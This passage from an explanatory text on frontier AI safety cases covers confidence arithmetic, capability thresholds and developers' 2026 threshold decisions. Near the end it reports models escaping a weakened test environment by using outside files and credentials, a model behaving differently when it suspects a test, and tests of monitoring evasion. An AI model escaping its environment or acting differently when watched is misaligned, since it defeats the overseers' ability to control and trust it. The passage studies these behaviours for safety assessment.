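*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic to part of the cyber template. It examines the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. That period allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case, and one to take the model offline. The claim rests on three judgements about evidence and four supporting assumptions.

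Barrett and colleagues used two methods from Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework. The "sum of doubts" method is Adams's inequality, and the product method multiplies the components' probabilities. With illustrative values such as 60 percent for timely detection, the product method gave 20 percent confidence in the claim. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the sum of doubts method gave no guaranteed minimum confidence. For 95 percent confidence in the claim, either method would require about 99.3 percent confidence in each of the seven components. A full safety case has many more components, and Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach.

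Only the product method assumes independence, although they state that both methods do. Adams's inequality holds however the doubts are related. They also treat the probability that all the premises are true as the probability of the conclusion, which may understate how likely the conclusion is.

Both methods also penalise careful arguments. If a developer breaks one vague step into five explicit ones, each with a little doubt, the calculated confidence can fall even though the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments for this, but these reintroduce subjective judgement. Barrett and colleagues also propose having language models play the experts on a panel that estimates the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, though they could still be wrong.

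Separate arguments for the same conclusion can raise confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have a 60 percent chance of containing only true premises, the probability that both have a false premise is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the conclusion is at least 84 percent likely. Two arguments that use the same list of threats aren't independent, because a missing threat could undermine both.

Researchers disagree about whether developers should use such numbers. Goemans and colleagues stated the threshold for their top claim in words because they thought a number would imply more rigour than current methods can deliver. But they also suggest that giving each claim a probability might improve the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby would use absolute values cautiously, and mainly for less critical systems.

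In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the organisation SaferAI wants developers to state the maximum risk they accept as a probability and a severity of harm. Otherwise, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has lowered its standards. SaferAI rated 12 developers' safety frameworks on this point, and all scored below 25 percent.

Rough numbers can be useful even when their total can't be trusted. In the shop example, a developer could use them to see that testing upkeep would strengthen the argument more than improving the freelancer test. Barrett and colleagues likewise recommend deciding which defeaters to investigate first by weighing how likely each is to hold, how much it would damage the case, and how much work it would take to settle.

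### From scores to capability levels

Many developers compare a model with fixed thresholds, which requires turning many scores into a capability level. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, proposes a method in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The evaluator groups tasks by difficulty, runs each task several times and plots the success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the success rate falls below a chosen cut-off, such as 10 percent.

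Suppose an agent succeeds in 98, 85, 40, 12 and 2 percent of attempts at difficulty levels 1 to 5. Its capability is at level 4 if the cut-off is a 10 percent success rate, and at level 2 if the cut-off is 50 percent. The agent may still complete tasks above its level if it can retry them.

Irregular then compares the levels with threat models. Each threat may be possible through several combinations of capabilities, and a model poses the risk if it reaches the minimum levels in any one of them. This is a capability map with levels in place of passes and failures. To argue that a model could not carry out a threat, the evaluator has to show that it misses at least one minimum level in every combination. The method doesn't include a way to find all the combinations, so Barnett and Thiergart's objection still applies.

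Microsoft's framework for frontier models uses benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, as early indicators. If a model does well on them, the company examines it more deeply for dangerous capabilities. This assumes that a model with modest general abilities won't have a dangerous specialised one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can rely on any such warning, because the early and the dangerous capability might share a cause and appear together, or both might appear between two rounds of testing.

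The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published guidance on what safety frameworks contain. According to SaferAI's summary, they typically cover how the developer identifies and assesses risks, its capability and risk thresholds, its safeguards, when it would pause, and who decides. The 12 frameworks SaferAI rated scored between 8 and 34 percent overall, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A developer arguing that a model could not do something needs that search to support the claim that its list of routes is complete. The scores are based on what developers wrote down, and a developer may do more in practice.

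### Threshold decisions in late 2026

Developers explain their decisions in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards published with its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

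Anthropic ran two automated tests of a model's ability to design or predict biological sequences. It describes each test as "necessary but insufficient", so failing either would have supported an argument that the model lacked the capability in question. The model didn't fail either test. On one, its average score beat at least three-quarters of 57 human participants, and on the other, it beat a simple use of a specialised protein model.

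The decision therefore rested on experts who worked with the model. The biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is the level of a world-leading specialist. No expert has yet rated any model at 4. The biology experts found that the model rarely had new ideas and often showed poor strategic judgement. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses would prevent it from replacing scarce experts.

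The argument depends most on the inference from what these experts got out of the model to what any well-resourced team could get. The chemistry experts disagreed widely. Two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. They mostly used an earlier version without safeguards, in which the weaknesses may have been worse, and Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

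In a harmless exercise about protecting crops from an engineered disease, specialist and generalist teams all used the model, and graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Although the exercise was small, with only five biologists, it suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise, but perhaps not the rarest kind.

Anthropic's argument that Mythos 5.1 was below the company's threshold for automating AI research has a different weakness. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of the automated tests, so Anthropic no longer ran them. It decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold mainly because staff who used the model found it wasn't close to replacing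 them, and because internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic redacted many of those measures, so the public can't check them.

In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Anthropic couldn't confidently say the acceleration inside the company was below 2 times, because METR had just estimated it at 1.88 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. However, METR's estimate was for a later internal model, so it doesn't directly contradict the conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

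The day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies if the company observes "or expects" the acceleration, and Anthropic now expected it from future models. The argument from what Anthropic had observed may have been sound, but it couldn't show that the acceleration would stay below the threshold.

By contrast, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems with little or no human guidance. OpenAI tightened its security and paused any Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements.

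When OpenAI released Astra in September, it classified the model as critical. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of turning known weaknesses into working attacks, and that it found and used two previously unknown weaknesses during testing. In expert-led tests, it found unknown weaknesses in a browser with strengthened defences and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox.

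The browser result is the strongest evidence because it tests finding and exploiting vulnerabilities together, against a well-protected target. We must still generalize from that browser to other well-protected systems, but this is a much smaller inference than using separate benchmark scores to judge whether a model could carry out a complete attack.

### When models pass the proxies

If a model passes a test of something a task requires, the evaluator can no longer use that test to argue that the model can't do the task. But the model may still be unable to do the whole task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an experiment in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10 percent of people succeeded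 with only the internet, for example, 34 percent would succeed with the model. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a process with several stages. The trial may have missed a modest effect, and because it tested models from mid-2025, it is weak evidence about what newer models could do.

Developers in this position often act as if the model has the capability. Anthropic isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, but it applies the safeguards for models that could. These safeguards include automatic filters, limits on who can get exemptions, and protection against theft of the weights. Developers can also restrict who gets the model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its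 large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

By November, OpenAI was no longer arguing that its models lacked the relevant capabilities in several areas. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's decision that both new models meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity and the lower, "high" threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra also meets the high threshold for AI self-improvement, while Sol does not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many of its tests by the threshold they help assess, which makes it easier to see which results a decision is based on.

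Once a developer grants that a model has a capability, the case for safety depends on whether the safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test that found no distinct jump in biological capabilities. The test's most important finding was that an early version, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all.

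A developer may also need evidence about what the model tends to do when nobody is directing it to cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and can evade monitoring. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping the environment. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

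A low rate of escape attempts in tests is evidence about propensity rather than capability, since a model that can escape may not try. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The low rate could mean that the model rarely tries to escape, or that it rarely tries when it suspects a test.
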